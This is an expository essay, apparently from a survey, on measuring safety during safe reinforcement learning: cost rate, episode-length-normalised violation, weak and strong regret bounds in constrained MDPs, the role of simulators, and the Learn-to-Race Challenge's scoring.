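The disagreement is larger on Safety Gymnasium's Point Circle, where a robot has to circle without leaving a permitted area. SAC-Lagrangian had a cost rate of 0.33, about twice TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.17. Its final policy had an episodic cost of 182, compared with 75 for TRPO-Lagrangian's and a limit of 25. But SAC-Lagrangian's EMCC was lower in every third of training, at 0.71, 0.26 and 0.21, compared with 0.83, 0.77 and 0.58 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

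Eckel and colleagues take this as evidence that training TRPO-Lagrangian was more dangerous. That conclusion holds only if a long violation does more harm than twice as many unsafe steps. A robot moving in circles can leave the permitted area and come back on every lap, and EMCC uses only the longest of these trips. If each unsafe step is a separate harm, SAC-Lagrangian was clearly worse.

In an episode of 1,000 steps, a robot that alternates between safe and unsafe steps has a cost of 500, but its longest violation is one step, so its value is 0.001. A robot that enters a hazard once, for ten steps, has a cost of 10 and a value of 0.01. The second robot therefore scores ten times worse, even though its cost is a fiftieth of the first robot's.

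The comparison on Point Circle also has a technical flaw, because the two algorithms collect rollouts of different sizes. On this task, each TRPO-Lagrangian rollout contains 20 episodes, while each SAC-Lagrangian rollout contains one. The highest value among 20 episodes is usually larger than the value of a single episode, even if the agents behave identically.

Suppose an agent has a value of 0.8 in 2% of its episodes and 0.1 in the rest. With one episode per rollout, the worst 10% of rollouts consist of the 2% at 0.8 and another 8% at 0.1, which gives an EMCC of 0.24. With ten episodes per rollout, about 18% of rollouts contain at least one bad episode, so the worst 10% all have a value of 0.8 and the EMCC rises to 0.8, although the agent's behaviour has not changed.

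Some of SAC-Lagrangian's advantage on Point Circle may therefore come from its smaller rollouts. Rollout size is less of a concern for the Circle2D-3 result. CPO's rollouts had ten episodes and WCSAC's had one, which should have raised CPO's score, but it was still lower than WCSAC's. Using the same number of episodes for every algorithm in step 3 would remove the problem.

Three seeds are also very few for a measure that depends mostly on the worst cases. On Circle2D-2, the SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC agents ignored the danger zone in some runs, while in others they stopped in one of the gaps and incurred no constraint cost. An average over three such runs may not describe any of them.

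EMCC usually fell during training for the two algorithms that learn only from recent experience, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, so their longest violations tended to come early. It showed no clear trend for the algorithms that reuse stored experience, and sometimes it rose. On Hopper Velocity, SAC-Lagrangian's EMCC went from 0.61 in the first third of training to 0.97 in the last. A measure that starts late would therefore miss much of the danger with TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, while one that stops early could miss it with the other algorithms.

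### Episodes that end early

Hopper Velocity also shows how short episodes can distort a comparison. An episode ends when the one-legged robot falls. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, a version of SAC whose penalty rises steeply as cost approaches the limit. But TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were much shorter.

Episodic cost can make a robot look safer because it falls early. A robot that falls after 100 steps, 60 of them unsafe, has an episodic cost of 60, while one that keeps going for 1,000 steps, 300 of them unsafe, has a cost of 300. The first robot's cost is a fifth of the second's, although it was unsafe for twice as large a share of its time. Cumulative violation and violation frequency have the same problem, because both compare the cost of an episode with the limit. If the limit is 25, an episode in which the robot falls after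 20 unsafe steps does not count as a violation.

EMCC corrects for this by dividing by episode length. In the first third of training, EMCC was 0.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.76 for SAC-LB, and Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely then. The gap is small and might be due entirely to rollout size, since TRPO-Lagrangian's rollouts had ten episodes and SAC-LB's had one. Over all of training, SAC-LB had a cost rate of 0.73, compared with 0.17 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and SAC-LB's final policy had a cost of 369 against a limit of 25.

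Dividing by episode length can also exaggerate the danger of short episodes. A robot that breaks the speed limit for 8 steps and falls after 10 has a value of 0.8, while one that breaks it for 300 consecutive steps in an episode of 1,000 has a value of 0.3.

Cost rate doesn't need this correction because it already divides by the number of steps. But neither measure includes the fall itself unless the cost function does, and for a real robot the fall could be the most damaging event in the episode. In CRAX's Pathway tasks, Tomilin and colleagues add a cost when the robot falls.

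## Regret in the theory of constrained learning

The measures so far describe completed training runs. Learning theorists instead try to prove, before a run starts, how much reward the agent can lose and how far it can exceed the cost limit while it learns. They call the lost reward regret.

### Weak and strong forms

Let $\pi^*$ be the best feasible policy, meaning the one with the highest return among those with $J_c \le d$, and suppose the agent runs policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. The regret of that episode is the return the agent gave up by not playing $\pi^*$. Theorists add this up over $K$ episodes, and add up the constraint violation beside it:

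$$R_{\text{weak}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k)\bigr), \qquad V_{\text{weak}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr).$$

Cumulative regret and cumulative constraint violation should be considered together because an agent can reduce regret alone by ignoring the limit, or violation alone by standing still.

Single terms in these sums can be negative. An unsafe policy may earn more than $\pi^*$, and a very safe one costs less than $d$. The strong forms drop the negative terms, so that nothing can offset a bad episode:

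$$R_{\text{strong}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\, J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k)\bigr), \qquad V_{\text{strong}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\, J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr).$$

Here are both violations for the three example runs, which have a limit of 25 and last 10,000 episodes:

| Run | Expected cost per episode | Weak violation | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 every time | 0 | 0 |
| B | alternates between 0 and 50 | 0 | 125,000 |
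| C | 250 for the first 1,000 episodes, then 0 | 0 | 225,000 |

Weak violation is zero for all three runs because their average cost is 25. Weak regret can be just as uninformative. Suppose that in run B the policy with a cost of 50 has a return of 30, the policy with a cost of 0 has a return of 10, and the best feasible return is 20. The agent's return is 10 above the best feasible return in one episode and 10 below it in the next, so its weak regret is also zero. Both weak measures indicate perfect learning, although the agent is unsafe in half of its episodes.

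Some theorems bound weak violation throughout the run, not just at the end. Such a bound could rule out run C, whose weak violation is 225,000 after 1,000 episodes. But run B could satisfy it and still have unsafe episodes forever, because its weak violation never rises above 25.

Theorists usually state bounds as growth rates, leaving out constants and logarithms. If total violation over $K$ episodes grows like $\sqrt{K}$, the average per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, so a run 100 times as long has a tenth of the average violation. The square root comes from estimation error. After $n$ observations, the error of an average is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the sum of these errors over $K$ episodes is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{K}$. For regret, no algorithm can improve on this rate in general, even without constraints.

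A bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $K$. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain that a sublinear bound on strong violation restricts how many episodes can exceed the limit by at least $\epsilon$. Each such episode adds at least $\epsilon$ to the total, so there can be at most $V_{\text{strong}}/\epsilon$ of them. If strong violation is 100 after 10,000 episodes, at most 100 episodes exceeded the limit by 1 or more. A bound on weak violation does not restrict the number of such episodes.

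### Why Lagrangian methods oscillate

A simple Lagrangian method can produce run B. Suppose a robot can take a fast route through hazards, with a return of 30 and a cost of 50, or a slow route around them, with a return of 10 and a cost of 0. For a penalty weight $\lambda$, the method looks for the policy that maximizes $J_r - \lambda(J_c - 25)$. The fast route scores $30 - 25\lambda$ and the slow route $10 + 25\lambda$, so the fast route scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 0.4 and lower when it is above.

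The best feasible policy picks each route half of the time, which gives a return of 20 and a cost of 25. Its score is 20 at every weight $\lambda$. Both routes also score 20 at $\lambda = 0.4$, and at any other weight one of them scores higher.

Suppose the weight rises by 0.004 for each unit of cost above the limit and falls by 0.004 for each unit below. At a weight of 0.35, the robot takes the fast route, and the weight rises to 0.45. The robot then takes the slow route, the weight falls back to 0.35, and the cycle repeats forever. Even with smaller changes in the weight, the robot would still jump between costs of 50 and 0. Methods that gradually adjust the policy swing more smoothly, but they can also circle the balance point without settling.

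The average over the cycle is exactly right, however, and older guarantees for Lagrangian methods rely on this. They cover a mixture policy, which picks one of the $K$ policies visited in training at random before each episode and follows it to the end. Its expected cost is

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_c(\pi_k) = d + \frac{V_{\text{weak}}(K)}{K}.$$

If weak violation grows like $\sqrt{K}$, the mixture's excess over the limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. These guarantees don't cover the last policy or a chosen checkpoint, which are what people normally deploy. In run B, the last policy has a cost of either 0 or 50. With neural networks, deploying the mixture instead would mean storing every network that training produced.

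There is a limit to how much extra reward an agent can get by breaking the constraint. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows this for a simpler problem, in which the learner selects a controller in each round. To earn more than the best feasible policy in a given round, a policy has to go over budget in that round. Each unit of cost over the budget then gains it at most $\lambda^*$ in extra reward, where $\lambda^*$ is the weight at the balance point. The robot's fast route fits this exactly, since an excess of 25 earns it $0.4 \times 25 = 10$ more than the best feasible policy. Summing over episodes gives

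$$R_{\text{strong}}(K) \le R_{\text{weak}}(K) + \lambda^*\, V_{\text{strong}}(K).$$

In run B, strong regret is 50,000, or 0.4 times the strong violation of 125,000. A low strong violation therefore also limits how much reward can be lost while weak regret stays low, as long as $\lambda^*$ is not too large.

### Bounds on strong violation

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) defined both forms and analysed four algorithms for problems with finitely many states and actions and unknown transition probabilities. Two of them use linear programming and act on favourable estimates of whatever the agent is still unsure about, so the agent tries unfamiliar actions and either does well or learns that the estimates were wrong. The researchers proved $\sqrt{K}$ bounds on strong regret and strong violation for these two, but could bound only the weak forms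 for the other two, which are Lagrangian. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

The question matters because linear programming is slow on large problems. In every episode, even the less computationally demanding of the two algorithms solves a linear program whose size is proportional to the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps. With 10,000 states, 10 actions and 1,000 steps, the program has about 100 million variables. Lagrangian methods avoid solving these programs, and most constrained algorithms for neural networks are Lagrangian.

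*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, whose penalty includes the square of the violation, and proves $\sqrt{K}$ bounds on both strong forms. But the learner needs to be given a strictly feasible policy, meaning one with a cost below the limit, and a lower bound on how far below the limit that cost is. It runs this policy repeatedly at the start to gather data. The method also needs much more computation. With the settings in the proof, the bound on the number of planning problems solved in the $k$th episode after this phase grows like $k^5$.

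The 2024 paper by Müller, Alatur and colleagues removed the need for a known policy. Their method adds two terms to the Lagrangian. One is a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are, and the other discourages large penalty weights. The entropy bonus is easy to add to the example. If the robot gets a bonus of 5 times the entropy of its choice of route, it takes the fast route with probability

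$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(20 - 50\lambda)/5}}.$$

At a weight of 0.35 this is 62%, which gives an expected cost of 31.1. If the weight adjusts as before, the expected costs in the next three episodes are 28.2, 26.6 and 25.8, so they settle at the limit and no longer jump across it.

The added terms usually shift the solution a little away from the best feasible policy. The proof therefore weakens them for longer runs, which slows convergence. The resulting bound of $K^{0.93}$ is only just sublinear. Reducing the bound on average violation tenfold would take more than 100 trillion times as many episodes.

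*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) recovers the $\sqrt{K}$ rate with a different change. Its penalty weight has only two values, zero when the estimated cost is within the limit and otherwise large enough that a policy cannot gain by breaking the limit. With a weight of 1 in the robot example, the fast route scores $30 - 25 = 5$, the slow route scores 10 and the even mixture scores 20, so the best feasible policy now scores highest. The ordinary Lagrangian raises the slow route's score for its unused budget, and removing that bonus prevents the offsetting. Setting the large weight requires knowing the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint.

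A $\sqrt{K}$ bound on strong violation still allows some bad episodes, possibly including the last. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, prove that their policies converge to the best feasible one and that total strong violation barely grows with $K$. Their agent aims for a cost below the real limit, by a safety margin that shrinks as it learns. Earlier work used such margins to bound weak violation, which only requires the margins to outweigh the errors in total. To bound strong violation, the margin must shrink no faster than the errors throughout training. The tradeoff is that strong regret grows like $K^{5/6}$, faster than $\sqrt{K}$.

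All these Lagrangian results assume Slater's condition, which requires a strictly feasible policy, meaning one whose cost is below the limit. Müller and colleagues' 2024 method and Zuo and colleagues' method do not need to know this policy, but their proofs use the margin between its cost and the limit to set the algorithm's parameters. The condition fails at the cost limit of zero that Wagner and colleagues recommend for catastrophes, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

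Two recent papers do not assume Slater's condition. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) proves $\sqrt{K}$ bounds on regret and strong violation when costs come from a fixed distribution. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) obtains the same rates when rewards and costs can change arbitrarily between episodes. It assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, and its algorithm's running time does not depend on the number of states. Both papers bound only weak regret for the reward. Without Slater's condition, $\lambda^*$ has no general upper bound, so strong regret could be much higher.

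| Method | Strong violation | Regret | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$, strong | A feasible policy exists |
| Müller and colleagues (2023) | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$, strong | The learner knows a strictly feasible policy |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$, strong | A strictly feasible policy exists |
| Stradi and colleagues (2024) | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$, strong | The learner knows the largest possible margin |
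| Zuo and colleagues (2026) | Nearly constant | $K^{5/6}$, strong | A strictly feasible policy exists |
| Stradi and colleagues (2026) | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$, weak | A feasible policy exists |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$, weak | A feasible policy exists, and the problem is linear |

### An experiment with opposite rankings

Müller, Alatur and colleagues also tested whether error cancellation, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones, happens in practice. They generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made actions with high rewards tend to be bad for the constraint. If they had drawn the reward and the constraint independently, the two would probably have conflicted very little, and the constraint would have been easy to satisfy. They compared Efroni and colleagues' two Lagrangian algorithms with versions that include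 the added terms, trying six parameter settings for each algorithm and averaging over five runs.

The standard algorithms did better on weak regret. Their weak regret for reward could even be negative, because their policies were unsafe and so earned more on average than the best feasible policy. The modified algorithms did better on strong regret. Their swings above and below the limit died down, while those of the standard algorithms continued throughout training. As in the robot example, changing the learning rate of the standard algorithms made the swings faster or slower but no smaller.

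So which algorithm did better depended on whether weak or strong regret was used. But this is a tiny problem, built so that reward and safety conflict, and one such example cannot show how often the rankings would disagree on other tasks. Müller and colleagues also chose the parameters by experiment. With the values from their proof, the benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear.

### No violation in any episode

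Even a nearly constant bound on strong violation allows some unsafe policies. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that methods with such a bound are therefore unsuitable where a single violation could cause serious problems, as in autonomous driving. They require $J_c(\pi_k) \le d$ in every episode, with high probability over the whole run.

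Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee that the agent satisfies the constraints in every episode, because the agent has no data before the first episode and any policy it picks could be infeasible. The theorems therefore assume that the agent starts with a policy it knows to be strictly feasible. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues suggest that for a race car this could be the policy of a driver who stays well within the track but may be very slow. Such a policy is valuable prior knowledge, so it is difficult to compare these methods fairly with methods that start without any.

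*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gave the first method with $\sqrt{K}$ regret and no violations when the transition probabilities are unknown. The agent must start with a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, because it needs some slack to try anything new. It repeats this policy until a pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. From then on, it plays the policy with the highest optimistic return among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

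Suppose the limit is 25. If the starting policy has a cost of 5, the midpoint is 15, and the estimate can be 10 too high. If the starting policy has a cost of 23, the midpoint is 24, and the estimate can be only 1 too high. Errors shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ episodes, so the agent in the second case has to repeat its starting policy for about 100 times as many episodes.

Later methods let the agent explore sooner by randomising. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse one that tosses a weighted coin before each episode to choose between the starting policy and a new one. Let $b$ be the cost of the starting policy, $m = d - b$ its margin, and $w$ a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost. If $w$ is above the limit, the agent can choose the new policy with probability

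$$\frac{m}{w - b},$$

which brings the expected cost to at most $d$. For a completely unknown policy in an episode of 1,000 steps, $w$ is 1,000. With a limit of 25, the starting margin then has this effect:

| Cost of the starting policy | Margin | How often the agent can try the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1 episode in 40 |
| 15 | 10 | 1 episode in 98 |
| 23 | 2 | 1 episode in 489 |

As the agent learns more about the new policy, $w$ falls. Once $w$ reaches 50, an agent whose starting policy has no cost can use the new policy in half of its episodes.

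This example also shows that "no violation in any episode" can be a weak guarantee. An agent whose starting policy is to stand still can try an unknown policy in one episode out of 40 and spend all 1,000 steps of that episode in hazards. The episode still counts as safe under the theorem, because its expected cost before the coin toss was 25.

The best regret bounds for these methods used to grow like $\sqrt{K}/m$, so a small starting margin made learning slow for the whole run. Yu, Lee and colleagues improved how the bound depends on the length of an episode, but $m$ remained in the denominator. Zuo and Stradi removed most of this cost. Their agent first looks for a policy with a much larger margin, without violating the constraint during the search, and then uses that policy as its new fallback. If $M$ is the largest margin that any policy can have, the regret is of order

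$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{M} + \frac{1}{mM}.$$

With $m = 0.01$, $M = 0.5$ and a million episodes, $\sqrt{K}/m$ is 100,000, while this expression is 2,200. Zuo and Stradi prove that no method that avoids violations can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the guarantee to problems with linear structure, which can have very many states. Its agent falls back on the known safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

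An agent that doesn't know a safe policy can still keep its total violation from growing with $K$. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent spends a fixed number of episodes on estimation, during which its policies may be unsafe. With high probability, every later policy is feasible. Run C follows the same pattern, except that here the unsafe period doesn't grow with the length of training. Liu and colleagues have a second algorithm for this case, but its constant bound on violation applies to the weak form, and run B would satisfy that bound.

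### Expected costs and realised costs

These quantities differ from cost rate in what they count. Regret and violation in the theorems use $J_c(\pi_k)$, the expected cost of the policy, while cost rate counts the unsafe steps that actually occurred. The two are closely related for weak violation. If $C_k$ is the cost that the agent actually incurs in episode $k$, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k - d) = K\,(\rho_c T_{\text{ep}} - d).$$

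The check $\rho_c T_{\text{ep}} \le d$ from the discussion of cost rate therefore tests for weak violation, using realised costs instead of expected ones. Random variation in episode costs makes little difference over a long run. If episode costs vary independently around their expected values with a standard deviation of 25, the total over 10,000 episodes has a standard deviation of 2,500, or 1% of run A's total. Tomilin and colleagues' cumulative violation is the empirical version of strong violation.

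For strong violation, the difference between expected and realised cost matters much more. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the fast and slow routes has an expected cost of 25 every time, so its strong violation is zero. A robot that alternates between the routes has a strong violation of 125,000 over 10,000 episodes, even though both robots spend about 250,000 steps in hazards and have a cost rate of about 0.025.

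Müller, Alatur and colleagues argue for the strong form on the grounds that driving very safely in one episode does not make up for crashing in the previous one. This is a good argument, but it counts equally against the limit on expected cost, which lets safe episodes make up for crashes under the same policy. Strong violation measures how far the agent's policies exceeded that limit, so a low value does not mean that little harm occurred.

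### Small problems and large constants

Most of these theorems cover problems with a finite number of states, and their bounds grow with that number. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, Yu, Lee and colleagues list the bound on strong violation for Efroni and colleagues' linear programming methods as $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$, without constants and logarithms. On a grid of 625 squares with four actions and 200 steps per episode, that is 50 million times $\sqrt{K}$. An agent that was unsafe at every step would have a total cost of $200K$. The bound is smaller than that only after about 62 billion episodes.

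For robots with continuous sensors, theorists need other assumptions. Vignola and colleagues assume that the robot's true behaviour lies within a known distance of an initial model, which could come from a simulator or stored data. Their proof covers a statistical model called a Gaussian process. For harder tasks, including some from Safety Gym, they instead use a set of neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

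A bound that does not grow can also be very large. The constant in Liu and colleagues' bound on weak violation includes the term $H^5S^3A/m^2$. For a problem with five states, five actions, five steps and a margin of 1, this term is about 2 million, although a single episode can exceed the limit by at most 5.

Growth rates are therefore a poor guide to which algorithm does less harm in a run of a given length. If one algorithm has a total violation of $\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ episodes and another has a constant total of 1,000, the first has the lower total until episode one million. Ray and colleagues trained their simplest robot for 10,000 episodes, after which the first algorithm would have a total violation of 100.

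## The case for reporting all three, and when harm during training counts

The argument for reporting safety regret alongside the final policy's reward and cost has three premises:

1. The three numbers can vary separately, so knowing two of them does not reveal the third.
2. Each number matters to someone who trains, deploys or studies a policy.
3. Unsafe actions during training can do real harm.

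The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because most agents train in simulators.

### Three numbers that vary separately

The final policy is a tiny part of a training run. Eckel and colleagues trained CPO on Safety Gymnasium's Point Goal task for 10 million steps, collecting ten episodes between updates. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the run produces about 1,000 policies. If the last of them has a cost of 50 per episode instead of 0, the cost rate of the whole run rises by only 0.00005.

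These are their results on Point Goal, in which a simple robot drives to goals around hazards, with a cost limit of 25. The last column multiplies the cost rate by 1,000 steps:

| Method | Final return | Final cost | Cost rate | Average cost of a training episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-LB | **26.4** | 64.6 | 0.06 | 60 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 57.1 | 0.06 | 60 |
| CPO | −0.4 | 42.6 | **0.01** | 10 |
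| WCSAC | −5.1 | 42.0 | 0.16 | 160 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1.6 | **27.1** | 0.05 | 50 |

A different method comes first on each measure. CPO and WCSAC ended with almost the same cost, although WCSAC's cost rate was at least ten times CPO's.

CPO's final policy exceeded the limit, with a cost of 42.6. This is surprising because its average training episode was well within the limit, even allowing for rounding in the cost rate.

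This evidence is thin because it comes from ten test episodes for each of three seeds. The worst half of the episodes had an average cost of 85.2, exactly twice the overall average, so the other half had no cost. With costs this uneven, the standard error of the average is at least 8 and probably much larger, so the true average cost could be below 25.

CPO also seems to have failed to learn the task in Eckel and colleagues' runs. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports a return of 20.5 for CPO on Point Goal, with a cost of 27.4. The low cost rate in Eckel and colleagues' runs may therefore have come from robots that rarely went anywhere, and the high test costs from a few that got stuck in a hazard, though this is a guess. The example still supports the first premise, because someone who chose a method by cost rate alone would have picked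 CPO, which earned almost no reward and may have broken the limit.

The reverse also happens. In GUARD, the safety layer ended with a safer policy than TRPO-Lagrangian after twice as much cost in training.

The measures differ less when averaged over many tasks. Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on 18 environments. Ranking them by how far their final policies exceeded the limit gives the same order as ranking them by cost rate, except that the two Lagrangian methods swap places. In that experiment, final violations alone would therefore have been a good guide to regret. However, all five algorithms learn only from recent experience. Regret seems to add more information when the methods explore in different ways, as in Eckel and colleagues' mixture of algorithms or GUARD's safety layer with its unprotected warm-up.

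### Who needs each number

A company that buys a warehouse robot with an already trained policy needs to know how much work the robot will do and how often it will hit something. If the robot was trained in a simulator, the number of simulated collisions does not matter to the buyer. A company whose robot learns on the warehouse floor also needs to know the safety regret, because the robot may hit staff while it is learning.

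Some systems have no final policy. A recommender system that keeps updating from its users' clicks is always in training, so everything it does happens during training. Ray and colleagues mention recommenders that expose users to extremist or psychologically harmful content, and question-answering systems that give false answers about medical emergencies. A system that learns to avoid such outputs by trial and error on real users harms some of them in the process.

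These examples support reporting all three numbers, but not giving them equal weight. The buyer of the trained robot can reasonably ignore safety regret during training.

### The objection from simulators

Ray and colleagues concede that unsafe exploration is "usually not concerning" when all training happens in a simulator. A simulated robot causes no real injury or damage, whether it spends 25 steps in hazards or 250,000. On this view, only the final policy matters, because it is the only one that will control a real machine.

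Penalising simulated harm may also make the deployed policy worse. An agent may learn most about danger by running into it, much as pilots practise engine failures in flight simulators, where mistakes are safe. In Tomilin and colleagues' experiment on Walker Pathway, training without constraints for half the run led to better final policies that were still within the limit. A ranking that included regret would count that period against the method, even though it was harmless.

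Simulators are also so fast that training from scratch on a real machine often makes little sense. On CRAX's arm-reaching task, Tomilin and colleagues train PPO for 500 million steps in 13 minutes on one graphics processor. The simulated arm acts 50 times a second, so a real one would need 116 days of continuous movement to take as many steps. The safety regret of such a run describes training that nobody is likely to do on a physical arm.

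Ray and colleagues forecast that training would move into the real world, and four years later Ji and colleagues repeated the forecast in nearly the same words. Meanwhile, simulation has become much faster. On three tasks that CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium share, CRAX's peak speed is 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's. Faster physics makes it more attractive to keep training robots in simulators, but it does little to predict how a pedestrian or a patient will react. The forecast is therefore most plausible for systems that learn from people, but these benchmarks do not simulate such systems.

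### Fine-tuning on a real machine

One reply to the objection is that training may start in a simulator and finish on a real machine. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer well to complex, safety-critical applications. A developer who shares that worry can let the policy keep learning on the real machine, where its mistakes can cause harm.

This is a good reason to measure regret, but it changes when the count should start. Take the three example runs with a cost rate of 0.025, and suppose that the developer moves the agent from a simulator to a real robot after 5,000 of the 10,000 episodes:

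| Run | Cost per episode | Cost in the simulator | Cost on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 every time | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| B | alternates between 0 and 50 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| C | 250 for the first 1,000 episodes, then 0 | 250,000 | 0 |

Run C looked worst under several measures of regret, but here it does no real harm if the policy behaves the same way on the real robot as in the simulator. An imperfect simulator cannot guarantee this, so a better test would measure regret after a change of environment.

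Ray and colleagues suggest two such tests for future work. The first moves the agent to an environment with the same task but different safety requirements and measures how quickly it adapts. The second keeps the safety requirements but changes the task, and the network may forget what it learnt about safety while it learns the new task. Safety Gym already has the environments for the first test, because each task comes in versions with few and many hazards.

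### Whether simulated regret predicts real regret

Another reply is that simulated harm hurts nobody but can still tell us about real harm. Car makers learn about real crashes by crashing cars with dummies inside. If a method that causes fewer accidents in simulation also causes fewer in reality, a developer who plans to train on a real machine should prefer it.

The benchmarks provide no direct evidence for this forecast. Safety Gym, GUARD, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX all run in simulation, and none of the four papers compares regret in a simulator with regret on a physical robot.

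The indirect evidence is discouraging, because results vary between robots even in simulation. In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods were safest on legged robots but struggled to earn reward with robot arms. Methods that correct individual actions did well on both reward and safety with the arms, but had trouble learning a safe policy for a four-legged robot. A ranking from one simulated robot may therefore not apply to another, let alone to a real one.

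Results also depend on the implementation. Ji and colleagues compared their own version of FOCOPS with the original code on Car Button, in which a wheeled robot has to press the right buttons. Their version ended with a cost of 30, while the original ended with a cost of 150 and much more reward. These comparisons concern final policies, but there is little reason to expect regret to be more stable.

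Real training would also differ from a benchmark run in ways that affect regret. The policy would probably start with some competence, the run would be far shorter, and someone would be standing by to stop the robot.

Forecasts based on how a method works are more reliable. For example, the safety layer's unprotected warm-up would also be a problem on a real robot. Measuring regret in simulation can expose such weaknesses before anyone builds a robot. Simulated regret is reasonable evidence that a method relies on early violations, but it doesn't reliably predict how many will occur on a particular machine.

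### Learning from stored records

Regret during training does not apply to offline learning, so DSRL reports only final reward and cost. An agent that learns from stored data incurs no cost during training and takes no environment steps, so its cost rate is undefined.

Collecting the records may have involved harm, however. When a hospital learns a treatment policy from ten years of patient files, the training adds no harm to what already happened. But if a company sends out a badly trained robot to gather the data, the collisions count as harm from the method, even though they happened before training, and a fair comparison with an online method would include them.

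The same applies after offline training. Developers can cause harm that the training did not if they try several of the resulting policies on a real machine to choose the best, or let the chosen policy continue learning there.

### The Learn-to-Race Challenge

The Learn-to-Race Challenge was a simulated car racing competition that made safety during learning part of the score. *Learn-to-Race Challenge 2022* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes its rules and results. The 46 teams had to write agents that drove a full-size racing car as fast as possible without leaving the track.

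In the first stage, teams could practise as much as they liked on a model of Thruxton Circuit in the United Kingdom. The ten best could advance to the second stage, on a track in Las Vegas that their agents had never seen. Each agent could practise and continue learning there for one hour. The organisers then froze its networks and tested it.

The car committed an infraction when two of its wheels left the drivable area, when it hit something, or when it made too little progress. The organisers counted infractions during the practice hour because they wanted agents to be safe whenever they interacted with the environment, an idea they credit to Ray and colleagues.

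They ranked teams first by success rate, the share of track segments that the car completed in the test. For teams with the same success rate, the score was

$$\frac{v_i}{v_{\max}} + \max\left(1 - \frac{n_i}{n_{\text{med}}},\; -1\right),$$

where $v_i$ is team $i$'s average speed, $v_{\max}$ is the highest speed of any team, $n_i$ is the team's number of infractions in practice and $n_{\text{med}}$ is the median number.

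Suppose the median is 4. A team with 80% of the top speed and 2 infractions scores $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$, while the fastest team, with 6 infractions, scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Safe practice could therefore make up for a much lower speed. But infractions beyond the eighth made no difference, because the second term could not fall below −1. Teams were also ranked by success rate first, so regret was in effect only a tie-break. A team that crashed 50 times in practice and then drove perfectly would beat a team that practised without an infraction but failed one segment.

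The formula did not separate the leading teams. Of the eight teams in the second-stage results for agents that used a single camera, five completed every segment with no infractions, so the median number of infractions was zero and the formula divides by zero. Those five teams differed only in speed, which ranged from 30 to 93 km/h.

It is also unclear what the published infractions measure. According to the rules, they come from the practice hour, but the first-stage results also list infractions, and that stage had no practice hour. The second-stage figures come in thirds, such as 3.667, which would make more sense if they were averages over three test laps.

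### How the winning team used its practice hour

*Learn 2 Rage* (Mares, Podgorski and Reid, 2024) describes the fastest single-camera team's entry. The team began with reinforcement learning, using SAC to steer from camera images. It added penalties for sharp steering and for spending too long in a segment, but none of these agents completed the track without an infraction.

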